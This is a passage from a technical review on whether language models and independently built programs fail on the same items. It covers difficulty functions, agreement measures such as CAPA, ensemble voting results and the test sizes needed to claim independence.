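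Mixing two models may help little even when they are equally good. On general knowledge questions, Qwen2-7B was right 66.2% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 66.4%. Combining three answers from each gave an accuracy of 70.7%, compared with 69.0% for six Qwen answers and 71.3% for six Llama answers. In another test, Li and colleagues combined 30 answers from Qwen, then added a second model. Adding Llama raised accuracy by about 2 points, while adding a model 5 points weaker than Qwen lowered it by more than 1.5 points.

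Chen's comparison was more favorable to mixing models. It compared repeated answers from the best model with answers from six models whose accuracy on MMLU-Pro was between 74% and 86.5%. The error correlation was 0.80 between answers from the one model and 0.42 between the different models, so three answers amount to 1.15 effective votes when they come from one model and 1.63 when they come from different models. With three answers each, the mixed ensemble was 2.7 points more accurate on average and was ahead in all 60 random splits of the data, by 1 to 5 points. On MATH-500, where the correlation between models was 0.59, it was ahead by 2 points, a difference that was not statistically significant. By contrast, when Chen formed every group of three from 15 models of unequal quality, the vote on MMLU-Pro was on average 10 points less accurate than the group's best member.

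Voting improved accuracy only slightly on *BioEVAL* (2026), a test of bioengineering knowledge. A vote of the three most accurate models matched the best model's 90.0%, and votes of the top five and top seven reached 91.1%. Some competent models made quite different errors from weaker ones, but the weaker models' low accuracy limited their value in a vote.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* chose ensembles without using labels for the test questions. It measured how well 38 models' answers to unrelated prompts compressed together, assuming that text produced in similar ways shares more structure. Groups of five chosen for diversity on this measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than other groups of similar accuracy, and slightly more correct ones. The vote gave no answer unless at least three models agreed,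 so many of the avoided errors probably became unanswered questions. The chosen groups were compared with other ensembles, so it is unclear whether they beat their own best members.

Mixing models also helped in forecasting, where an ensemble can average probabilities instead of voting. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, used five models to forecast 113 events, such as whether a politician would announce a candidacy by a certain date. When they divided five forecasts per question among the models, the best combination took two from a model trained specifically for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

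Grok 4 ranked third in accuracy on its own, but its forecasts differed more from those of the other leading models. Excluding it and choosing the best remaining combination lowered the ensemble's score by 1.7 points, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Excluding GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because either could largely replace the other. All five models had similar scores on their own, so adding one with different forecasts barely lowered the average quality.

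This experiment does not show that mixing models beats using five forecasts from the best model. Aitchison and colleagues had only three forecasts per model for each question, so every combination of five they tested included at least two models. They also picked the best combination on the same 113 questions they used to score it, which makes its advantage look larger than it would probably be on new questions.

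## How shared difficulty correlates the failures of independently built models

The judges in Kohli's panel made correlated errors even when they came from different model families. Some items are harder than others for every model, and this alone can correlate their failures, so the correlation doesn't prove that the judges share something such as training data.

Software engineers worked out in the 1980s that shared difficulty correlates the failures of independently built programs. They were studying N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and the system takes a majority vote. Writing several programs was expensive, but Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have started to experiment with many versions now that language models have made code cheap.

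### The difficulty function

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, imagined drawing programs at random from all those that programmers might write for one specification. Let d(x) be the share of these programs that fail on input x. Later authors call this the difficulty function.

Now draw two programs independently. On a given input x, each fails with probability d(x), so both fail with probability d(x)². The joint failure rate J is the average of d(x)² over the inputs that the programs will receive. Since a variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average,

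J = (average of d)² + variance of d.

The average of d is the expected error rate of each program, so the first term is the joint failure rate under independence. The second term is zero only if all inputs are equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee considered unlikely in most applications. (The θ statistic for ensembles estimates this variance from the members' own records.)

Suppose half the items have a 1% chance of defeating a randomly built model and the other half have a 19% chance:

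| Items | Error rate of each model | Joint failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Easy half | 1% | 0.01% |
| Hard half | 19% | 3.61% |
| **All** | **10%** | **1.81%** |

If the models failed independently, their joint failure rate would be 1%. The variance of difficulty adds 0.81 percentage points, and the error correlation is 0.0081/(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.09. Kappa is also 0.09, and Q is 0.38.

The models share no design fault, and their failures are conditionally independent given whether the item is easy or hard. But if you don't know the item's difficulty, you can infer from one model's failure that the item is probably hard, because 95% of each model's failures are on hard items. This raises the chance that the other model also failed from 10% to 18.1%.

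The effect can be much larger when failures are rare. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and each of the rest causes between 1% and 10% of programs to fail. The average error rate is about 0.02%. Two programs have an error correlation of only 0.03, but they fail together about 145 times as often as independent programs would. A majority vote would need 17 programs to bring its error rate below one in a billion, whereas a calculation that assumed independence would suggest five.

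Adding programs can even make a vote worse. If 60% of programs fail on each input in a set that makes up 1% of all inputs, and none fail elsewhere, a single program has an average error rate of 0.6%, but the error rate of a majority vote approaches 1% as programs are added. Eckhardt and Lee proved that voting helps on average if there is no input on which more than half of the population fails. Their more general condition, which resembles the competence condition in *When are ensembles really effective?*, is that inputs on which slightly less than half of the programs fail are at least as common as inputs on which slightly more than half fail.

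These results are averages over many possible programs. Two particular programs could fail on completely different inputs, even if they came from a population for which all inputs are equally difficult.

### Methods that find different inputs hard

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both programs come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let each program come from a different development method, which might use its own programming language or testing procedure. If methods A and B have difficulty functions dA and dB, both programs fail on input x with probability dA(x) × dB(x). Averaging over inputs gives

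J = (average of dA) × (average of dB) + covariance of dA and dB.

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. Suppose method A's programs fail on 1% of the first half of the items and 19% of the second half, while method B's do the reverse. Each program has an overall error rate of 10%, but the joint failure rate is 0.01 × 0.19 = 0.19% on every item, about a fifth of the 1% expected if the programs failed independently. The error correlation is −0.09.

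Evidence of such a pattern is scarce. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation between difficulty functions in Knight and Leveson's data, and a negative one in an experiment with deliberately inserted errors. The review calls this experiment "rather a contrived one".

Mixing methods can help even if the covariance is positive. Because (dA − dB)² is never negative, dA × dB is at most the average of dA² and dB². A mixed pair's expected joint failure rate is therefore at most the average of the expected rates for a pair of A programs and a pair of B programs.

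A mixed pair's joint failure rate can exceed the lower of those two rates, though. Suppose method B's programs fail on 30% of the items that are easy for A and 20% of the items that are hard for A. A mixed pair then fails jointly on 2.05% of items, less than the 0.10 × 0.25 = 2.5% expected if the failures were independent. But two A programs would fail jointly on only 1.81%. The mixed pair is the worse choice despite its negatively correlated failures, because B's programs are less accurate.

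Littlewood and Miller also worked out how to divide several programs among a few equally good methods when only one program has to be right. It is best to spread the programs across the methods as evenly as possible, so with five programs and three methods, AABBC is better than AAABC. They found no such simple rule for a majority vote of three programs, and Littlewood and colleagues note that mixing methods can make such a vote less reliable.

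### Twenty-seven programs and a dispute

Knight and Leveson's experiment, in which multiple failures were about ten times as common as expected, is one of the best-known tests of independence. The number of inputs that defeated more than one program was 100 standard deviations above its expected value, and some inputs defeated eight of the 27 programs. Their table of shared failures makes it possible to calculate the measures for individual pairs. In each pair below, the programs come from different universities:

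| Programs | Failures of each | Shared failures | Expected if independent | ρ | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 20 | 2,297 and 936 | 325 | 2.1 | 0.22 | 0.99 |
| 7 and 12 | 71 and 427 | 71 | 0.03 | 0.41 | 1 |
| 3 and 22 | 2,297 and 9,656 | 52 | 22.2 | 0.006 | 0.41 |

Program 12 failed on every input that program 7 failed on.

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half involved two or more programs. They suggested that some parts of the problem may be harder for everyone, or that compilers and testing may catch individual slips but not the misunderstandings that many programmers share.

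Voting still lowered the average error rate, from 0.07% for single programs to 0.004% for groups of three. But the groups varied widely, and some were less reliable than some single programs.

The strongest criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and three of his former students. They argued that the problem was too small, that the students had worked too casually and that an acceptance test of 200 cases was inadequate. They also cited a UCLA study in which identical faults were rare.

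Knight and Leveson answered their critics in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Their programs had an average error rate of 0.07%, compared with 27% in the one earlier UCLA experiment for which they could report a figure. The acceptance test only screened programs that the students had already tested. The more recent UCLA study had counted identical faults and had not, as far as they could find, tested whether failures were independent. A NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities did test for independence and also rejected it. Eckhardt led the analysis, and one of the critics took part.

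Counting identical faults can miss dependence because different faults can cause failures on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson found many such cases, sometimes with the faults in unrelated parts of the programs. Their finding is compatible with Eckhardt and Lee's model, which requires only that the same inputs be difficult for different programmers, not that they make the same mistake.

Knight and Leveson concluded only that the versions did not fail independently on their problem, and they did not claim that N-version programming never works. Better development practices might reduce the dependence, though Knight and Leveson knew of no controlled experiment that had tested this. Under Eckhardt and Lee's model, separate development alone would not remove the dependence as long as some inputs were harder than others.

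### Risk and shared causes

Q, ρ and kappa, calculated over a whole test set, measure marginal dependence, which includes the effect of difficulty. To separate this effect from other causes, Littlewood and colleagues sort inputs into classes and split the joint failure rate of two particular programs into three terms:

J = p1p2 + covariance between classes + average covariance within classes.

The first covariance is positive if the two programs' error rates tend to be high in the same classes. The second is positive if the programs tend to fail on the same inputs within a class. Here are two pairs of models, all with error rates of 1% on the easy half of the items and 19% on the hard half:

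| | Pair X | Pair Y |
|---|---|---|
| Joint failure rate on easy items | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Joint failure rate on hard items | 3.61% | 7.61% |
| Joint failure rate on all items | 1.81% | 3.81% |
| Product of the error rates | 1% | 1% |
| Covariance between classes | 0.81% | 0.81% |
| Average covariance within classes | 0 | 2% |
| ρ over all items | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| ρ among hard items | 0 | 0.26 |

Someone relying on pair Y faces a 3.81% chance of a joint failure, whatever the cause. Marginal dependence is the right measure for that person, because subtracting the effect of difficulty would understate the risk. But a researcher who wants to know whether two models share a flaw should look within classes, because ρ over all items can be positive without one. Pair X has a positive ρ over all items, although its models don't tend to fail together beyond what difficulty explains.

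Marginal dependence also changes with the mix of easy and hard items. If the test set contained only the hard half, ρ for pair X would be zero and the joint failure rate would be 3.61%. Adding the easy half raises ρ to 0.09 and halves the joint failure rate. The marginal measures therefore describe a user's risk only if the test set has the same mix of difficulty as the items the models will face.

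Classes can be used to put a lower bound on the joint failure rate before anyone has counted joint failures. Multiplying the two models' error rates within each class and averaging the products gives a bound of 1.81% for both pairs. This bound holds as long as failures within a class are not negatively dependent. Littlewood and colleagues suggest that regulators use it to limit the reliability a developer can claim. For pair Y, the bound is less than half the true rate.

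### Estimating difficulty

To separate difficulty from other causes of shared failure, researchers need a measure of difficulty that does not come from the failures under study. Suppose two identical models fail on the same 10% of items, and a researcher labels those items hard and the rest easy. Both models then fail on every hard item and no easy item, so the covariance of their failures within each class is zero. Difficulty seems to explain all the dependence between them, even though the models are identical.

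Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) prove in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that for any pattern of dependence among m models, some hidden variable with at most 2^m values makes their failures conditionally independent. One such variable is the list of which models fail on the item. A claim of conditional independence is therefore uninformative unless it specifies the variable.

They also showed how much this matters in practice, using item response theory, a method from psychological testing. It estimates the models' abilities and the items' difficulties together from the correctness records. The chance that model j gets item i right is

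Φ(a_i × ability of model j + d_i),

where d_i is higher for easier items, a_i is how strongly ability affects success on the item, and Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a probability. Jo and colleagues then measured the correlation between what the formula left unexplained for each pair of models. On about 14,000 multiple-choice questions answered by 72 language models, letting difficulty vary between items removed much of the correlation and made some of it slightly negative.

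A second experiment is a reason for caution about that result. Jo and colleagues trained 40 random forests and 17 models of other types to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. When they estimated difficulty from the forests alone, the forests' errors seemed almost uncorrelated. When they added the other models, and then 25 artificial ones that erred at random, the forests' errors appeared correlated. The first estimate had counted the mistakes that forests tend to share as difficulty. The same thing happened when they estimated difficulty from OpenAI's models alone. Jo and colleagues could not tell whether the 72 language models had little excess correlation or were too similar for it to be detected.

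One way to avoid this is to classify items by something known in advance, such as the operating mode of a machine or the number of steps in a calculation. Another is to use human judgments. Kohli used disagreement among annotators, but it explained only 6.8% of the judge panel's shortfall. Items that people find equally hard may not be equally hard for language models. Any difference in difficulty that remains within a class looks like a shared flaw, so a poor or coarse measure of difficulty tends to exaggerate shared causes.

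A third option is to estimate difficulty from other models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* applies this to a related quantity, how often models that get a question wrong choose the same wrong answer. For each pair of its 38 models, it estimates the expected agreement from the other 36, so the pair's own answers don't affect the estimate. But if most of the 36 learned the same falsehood as the pair, the shared error will look like a property of the question. The same is true of Eckhardt and Lee's difficulty function, in which an input that exposes a common misconception counts as difficult however simple it is.

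Human ratings and estimates from other models can thus err in opposite directions. Jo and colleagues recommend deciding on theoretical grounds what the baseline may explain, then checking whether the result holds under several reasonable baselines. If two models' failures remain correlated after adjusting for difficulty estimated from a varied set of other models, a shared cause specific to that pair becomes more plausible. If the correlation disappears, it may have come from difficulty or from a flaw that all the models share.

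## Measuring whether language models make the same mistakes

Two models that have learned the same falsehood should give the same wrong answer, not just fail on the same question. A correctness record can't show whether their wrong answers match, because it marks every wrong answer as 0. Researchers who study language models therefore often compare the answers themselves.

Whether the difference matters depends on how people use the models. Suppose three models answer a four-option question whose correct answer is A, and two of them are wrong:

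| Use | Answers A, B, B | Answers A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| The most common answer wins | B wins | Three-way tie |
| Someone compares the two wrong models | They agree, so the error goes unnoticed | They disagree, which exposes an error |
| Each model acts on its own answer | Two harmful errors | Two harmful errors |

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* simulates hiring by firms that each use a language model to rank applicants, then interview the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When the firms used 20 language models, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants may have been poor candidates, but a good candidate is harmed when every model wrongly ranks them below the top quarter, even if the models make different mistakes.

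For cross-checking, both things matter. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* looks at the questions that at least one of two models gets wrong, and splits the share on which both give the same wrong answer into two factors:

(share on which both are wrong) × (how often they agree when both are wrong).

If two models each have an error rate of 20% and fail independently, both are wrong on 4% of questions and at least one is wrong on 36%. Both are therefore wrong on 11% of the questions where at least one is wrong, which is the first factor. If they choose the same wrong option 60% of the time when both are wrong, the second factor is 60%, and comparing their answers misses the error on 6.7% of the questions where at least one is wrong. This miss rate rises if the models fail on the same questions more often or choose the same wrong option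 more often.

### From error consistency to CAPA

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann introduced error consistency in 2020 to compare the mistakes of image classifiers with those of people. It is kappa calculated on correctness records:

error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

Error consistency covers only the first factor above.

Goel and colleagues kept this formula but redefined both kinds of agreement. They call the result Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA. A language model gives each option a probability, which we can write as q1(o) for model 1 and q2(o) for model 2. On one question,

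observed agreement = sum over all options of q1(o) × q2(o).

CAPA measures observed agreement as the chance that an answer drawn from one model's probabilities matches an answer drawn from the other's, averaged over all questions. If only the chosen answers are available, each has a probability of 1, and observed agreement is the share of questions on which the models choose the same option.

For chance agreement, let a1 and a2 be the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. Goel and colleagues imagine two independent models that give the correct option these probabilities on every question and divide the rest equally among the wrong options. If there are m options, both models choose a particular wrong one with probability (1 − a1)(1 − a2)/(m − 1)². There are m − 1 wrong options, so

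chance agreement = a1a2 + (1 − a1)(1 − a2)/(m − 1).

With two options and no probabilities, CAPA is the same as error consistency.

Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly, and both are wrong on 12, so both are right on 72. Chance agreement for CAPA is then 0.64 + 0.04/3 = 0.653.

| Same wrong option, out of 12 | Observed agreement | CAPA | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
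| 12 | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.50 |

CAPA is positive even in the last row, where the models never give the same wrong answer, because they are right together more often than independent models would be. CAPA combines the two factors into one number, so a value of zero doesn't show that the models fail independently. Suppose two models each answer half of a set of four-option questions correctly and never choose the same wrong option. If they fail together on a third of the questions, rather than the quarter expected if they failed independently, their CAPA is zero.

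Because CAPA uses probabilities, greater confidence can raise it without changing which answers the models rate most likely. Suppose a model gives the correct option 70% and each of three wrong options 10% on every question. If you compare this model with an exact copy, observed and chance agreement are both 0.52, so CAPA is zero. If both copies instead always gave 100% to one option, and were sometimes wrong, CAPA would be 1.

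### Similarity among more accurate models

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. They divided 130 models from a public Hugging Face leaderboard into five groups by accuracy, then compared each model with those in its group from other developers. On both MMLU-Pro and the reasoning tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, more accurate models had clearly higher CAPA. The trend also appeared within individual subjects and was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Other similarity measures showed similar trends, which makes it less likely that confidence alone explains the result.

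*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reached a similar conclusion using only the chosen answers. Its measure is the second factor from earlier, how often two models agree when both are wrong. The researchers applied it to the Hugging Face leaderboard and to HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford University, and used regression to estimate what raises the agreement:

| | Hugging Face | HELM |
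|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Agreement when both are wrong | 42% | 60% |
| Agreement if wrong answers were uniform guesses | 12.7% | 33% |
| Pairs above the uniform rate | 100% | 97.5% |
| Effect of same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Effect of same base architecture | +7.6 points | Not available |
| Effect of both models being one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

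HELM questions have four options, while most Hugging Face questions have ten, so the uniform rates differ. The effect of accuracy remains after adjusting for company and, on Hugging Face, for architecture and size.

Models from different companies can also give the same wrong answers. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same option on 99.87% of the HELM questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public statement connecting the two models.

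When grading answers, language models seem to favor models that make mistakes similar to their own. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. The correlation between a judge's scores and its CAPA with the graded models averaged 0.84. After adjusting for the graded models' accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was 10 points more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions.

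These studies used models from early 2025 or before. More recently, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* tested 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 42% and 60% above. If it is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, a question that only one model missed counts as 100%.

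The same paper grouped models by how often they chose the same option, and the groups reflected accuracy more than developer. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, was closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. But this measure counts shared correct answers as well as shared mistakes. Opus answered 86.9% of the questions correctly and Gemini 90.5%, so they had to agree on at least 77% even if they never made the same mistake.

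### Wrong options that attract everyone

Uniform guessing is a weak baseline for agreement because, on most tests, some wrong options are more tempting than others. Suppose 75% of the wrong answers to a four-option question go to one option and 12.5% go to each of the other two. Two models that choose their wrong answers independently from this distribution agree 0.75² + 2 × 0.125² = 59% of the time, almost exactly the HELM average. When two models draw independently from the same distribution, agreement is lowest if that distribution is uniform, so almost any real test will produce more agreement than uniform guessing.

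People and models tend to choose some of the same wrong options. On about 500 reading questions, *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.315 between how often models and people chose each wrong option. The correlation is modest, so human answers would be only a rough guide to which wrong options models choose.

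*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* instead estimated each option's appeal from other models. Wrong answers from two different models matched up to 3.2 times as often as uniform guessing predicts. They still matched more often than expected under a baseline that allowed for popular wrong options. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, this excess averaged 0.167 for the fifth of model pairs whose writing was most alike by the paper's measure, and 0.086 for the fifth whose writing was least alike.

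Some of this excess could still come from shared difficulty. The baseline accounts for some wrong options being more appealing than others, but its expected rate of joint failure depends only on the models' overall error rates. Suppose two models never fail on half of the questions and fail independently on 40% of the rest. When both fail, they choose the same option half the time, as any other pair would. Their excess on this scale would be 0.07, all of it due to shared difficulty.

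*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) used a different baseline, which accounted for each model's tendency to choose particular wrong answers, such as option B. GPT-4.1 and a Claude Haiku model chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 15 questions that both missed (67%), while the baseline predicted 31%. A simple preference for certain positions therefore can't explain the difference, but wrong options that tempt both models could, and 15 questions is a very small sample.

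Faulty answer keys can also make models appear to share mistakes. On one question in that study, the key was B and all four models answered D. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that later benchmarks have inherited errors in MMLU-Pro's answer key. When *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) corrected several benchmarks, the number of model errors often fell by more than half.

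Key errors can even create a trend with accuracy. Suppose 3% of the keys on a four-option test are wrong, and models' real mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options:

| Models' true accuracy | Agreement when the key marks both wrong |
|---|---|
| 60% | 36% |
| 95% | 89% |

The more accurate models make few real mistakes, so most of their answers that are marked wrong are correct, and the error is in the answer key. The models agree on these questions because they all give the correct answer.

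A related problem is that numerical errors can be correlated just because they are measured against the same value. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Each error was the difference between a forecast and the outcome, which was the same for all three models. If the events were fair coin tosses and two forecasters each said 50% plus or minus an independent random amount of about 10 points, their errors would have a correlation of 0.96. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, the models' errors in rating résumés had a correlation of about 0.65. Each error was the difference from one human rating, so any quirk in that rating affected every model's error.

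### Evidence against excess similarity

Jo and colleagues challenge these findings most directly, using an item response model that estimates models' abilities and items' difficulties together. For multiple-choice tests, they treated each answer option as a separate item, which turned 14,042 HELM questions into 56,168 items. The item response model could then account for both a question's difficulty and the appeal of a particular wrong option. With this baseline, they found much smaller correlations between language models than with the measures from the two 2025 studies. As the previous section explained, this left the question of excess similarity open for the HELM models.

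The Hugging Face data led Jo and colleagues to a clearer conclusion, that the models do have some excess similarity. They examined 451 mostly open models and allowed each model two kinds of ability. The models formed two clusters, which seemed to follow their contributors, families and development methods and did not correspond to overall accuracy or to strength in particular subjects.

Their analysis asks how much similarity remains after adjusting for difficulty, which is a separate question from whether it rises with accuracy. But difficulty alone could produce that trend too. Here are two populations of models whose failures are independent within each half of a test:

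| | Error rate on easy half | Error rate on hard half | Error correlation over all items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker models | 60% | 80% | 0.05 |
| Stronger models | 1% | 39% | 0.23 |

The weaker models fail often on everything, so we learn little about a question from one model's failure on it. The stronger models fail almost only on hard questions. Goel and colleagues checked for an effect of difficulty, found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, and concluded that difficulty was not a significant confounder. Their check does not rule out the effect in the table, which comes from mixing easy and hard questions and would not show up as greater similarity among the hard ones.

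*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* provides good evidence that, among the models tested, more accurate models agree more often when both are marked wrong. It is much less certain that they share more flaws in the models themselves, because tempting wrong options, faulty answer keys and differences in question difficulty could each account for part of the trend. The paper acknowledges that some wrong answers may be closer to correct and that some questions are harder than others.

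For someone relying on two models to catch each other's errors, the cause matters less. A wrong answer that both models give goes unnoticed whether it came from shared training data or a tempting option. (A correct answer that the key marks wrong does no harm, so key errors do need to be removed before estimating the risk.)

### Why mixing model families changes joint failure so little

People often look for independent failures by pairing models from different families. Gorbett and colleagues tested this on five sets of true and false claims, using 15 open models with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. They counted how often both models in a pair accepted a false claim. Because each claim has only two possible answers, two models that are both wrong must agree, so the joint failure rate includes every error that comparing their answers would miss.

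This comparison used mass-mean probes, which rely on the difference between the average activations for true and false claims, and logistic regression probes. With mass-mean probes, pairing across families lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With logistic regression probes, joint acceptance did not fall, as noted in the section on measures of overlap.

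Two of the five families had only one model each, and these models were less accurate than average. Since they could appear only in mixed pairs, they made mixing look worse. Here are the results for the other three families, with joint acceptance split into the part expected under independence, p1p2, and the part due to correlation, ρ√(p1(1 − p1)p2(1 − p2)):

| | Mass-mean, same family | Mass-mean, different families | Logistic, same family | Logistic, different families |
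|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error correlation | 0.364 | 0.295 | 0.421 | 0.378 |
| Independent part | 4.9% | 5.1% | 3.8% | 4.1% |
| Correlated part | 4.9% | 3.8% | 4.6% | 4.3% |
| Joint acceptance | 9.8% | 8.9% | 8.4% | 8.4% |

Mixing families can reduce only the correlated part, unless it also brings in more accurate models. With mass-mean probes, the average error rate was about 21%, so the square root in the formula is about 0.17. Lowering the correlation by 0.07 therefore removes only about 1.2 percentage points (0.07 × 0.17). With logistic probes, the correlation fell by less, and a slight increase in the independent part canceled the benefit.

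At these error rates, removing all correlation would lower joint acceptance from 9.8% to 4.9%. Halving both models' error rates while keeping the correlation at 0.364 would lower it slightly more, to about 4.6%.

Even the small benefit of mixing families is uncertain. Among pairs of similarly sized models, neither kind of probe showed a significant difference in error correlation between same-family and mixed pairs. Some of the correlation arose because both probes in a pair learned from the same examples. Training them on separate halves of the data lowered the correlation for logistic probes by about 0.04. The family comparison used only probes, so its figures may not apply to models' written answers.

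### Finding some shared errors without labels

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing which claims are true. They paired claims so that exactly one of each pair had to be true, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". If two models each accept both claims in a pair, they have accepted the same false claim. The number of such pairs is therefore a minimum for the number of false claims that both models accept.

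Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. If both also accept the true claim in 6 of those 10, the contradictions are enough to show that both accepted the false claim in at least 6% of pairs. In some or all of the other four, both models may have accepted the false claim and rejected the true one. Without labels, those pairs can't be distinguished from pairs that both models judged correctly.

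When Gorbett and colleagues asked the models directly, the models tended to say yes too often, which produced many contradictions. After the researchers corrected for this, the contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' own answers, depending on the set of claims, and between 5% and 77% of those in the probes. The method finds the fewest shared errors when models are consistent. If two models never contradicted themselves, the minimum would be zero even if they shared many false beliefs.

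## How much test data a claim of independence needs

If a test set has correct answers, you can count the items on which two models both fail, but accurate models may have almost no joint failures. Two models that each have an error rate of 1% and fail independently should fail together on 0.01% of items. A test of 1,000 items will then contain 0.1 joint failures on average, and about 90% of such tests will contain none.

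A count of zero joint failures is therefore weak evidence of independence. A pair that fails together on 0.1% of items, ten times the independent rate, would also have no joint failures in 37% of tests. The comparison depends on the ten or so items that model 1 gets wrong. If failures are independent, model 2 has a 1% chance of failing on each of those items, but even with a 20% chance of failing on each, it would get all ten right in 11% of tests.

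### The exact interval

Clopper and Pearson published the standard method for putting limits on a rate in 1934. The upper limit is the highest rate at which a count as low as the observed one would still have a 5% chance of occurring. If the joint failure rate is J, the chance of no joint failures in N items is (1 − J)^N. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/N), or roughly 3/N.

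For 1,000 items the limit is 0.3%, which is 30 times the independent rate of 0.01%. A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% at each end instead of 5% at one, so its upper limit is higher, at 0.37%. Chen uses two-sided intervals for the all-wrong rate. Chen found no question among 130 in science that all 52 models missed, and so could conclude only that the rate was below about 3%. In programming, all the models failed on the same 5 of 63 problems, and the interval runs from 2.6% to 17.6%.

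The amount of data needed grows quickly as models improve:

| Error rate of each model | Joint failure rate if independent | Chance of no joint failures in 1,000 items | Items needed to expect ten joint failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | Under 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 5% | 0.25% | 8% | 4,000 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 90% | 100,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 99.9% | 10,000,000 |

Even ten joint failures give only a rough estimate of J. If two models with 1% error rates fail together on ten of 100,000 items, the two-sided interval for J is 0.005% to 0.018%, which is about half to almost twice the rate expected under independence.

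Strong dependence is much easier to detect. If two models each have a 1% error rate and fail independently, they will both fail on two or more items in a 1,000-item test less than 0.5% of the time, so even two joint failures are good evidence against independence.

### Intervals for the other measures

The running example from the section on measures of overlap has 1,000 items, error rates of 10% and 5%, and 20 shared failures. That is enough data to give every measure a usable 95% interval:

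| Measure | Value | 95% interval | Value under independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint failure rate | 2% | 1.2% to 3.1% | 0.5% |
| Disagreement | 11% | 9% to 13% | 14% |
| Q | 0.76 | 0.59 to 0.86 | 0 |
| ρ | 0.23 | 0.13 to 0.33 | 0 |
| Kappa | 0.21 | 0.12 to 0.31 | 0 |

The first two intervals are exact. The other three use large-sample approximations, which require a reasonable number of items in all four cells of the two-by-two table. For Q, the approximation starts from the logarithm of the odds ratio, whose standard error is

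√(1/N11 + 1/N10 + 1/N01 + 1/N00).

If any cell is empty, this formula divides by zero. For accurate models, the empty cell is usually N00, the number of joint failures. Here is what happens when two independent models each fail on exactly ten of 1,000 items:

| Joint failures | Chance if independent | Joint failure rate | Disagreement | Q | ρ and kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0% | 2.0% | −1 | −0.01 |
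| 1 | 9% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.85 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.4% | 0.2% | 1.6% | 0.94 | 0.19 |

The true value of Q is 0, but about 90% of tests give −1, the value that indicates the greatest possible diversity, and almost all the rest give 0.85 or more. A common correction is to add 0.5 to every cell before calculating the odds ratio. When there are no joint failures, this changes Q from −1 to 0.63, but the approximate interval runs from −0.61 to 0.98, so the data barely constrain Q.

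ρ and kappa stay much closer to zero, but that can be falsely reassuring. At these error rates, a ρ of 0.09 means that the models fail together ten times as often as independent models would. The formula for J that Gorbett and colleagues use turns the upper limit on joint failures into one on ρ. If both error rates really are 1%, a joint failure rate of 0.3% corresponds to

ρ = (0.003 − 0.0001)/0.0099 = 0.29.

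So a test with no joint failures is compatible with any ρ up to about 0.29, and with any Q up to about 0.97.

### Confidence intervals for error consistency

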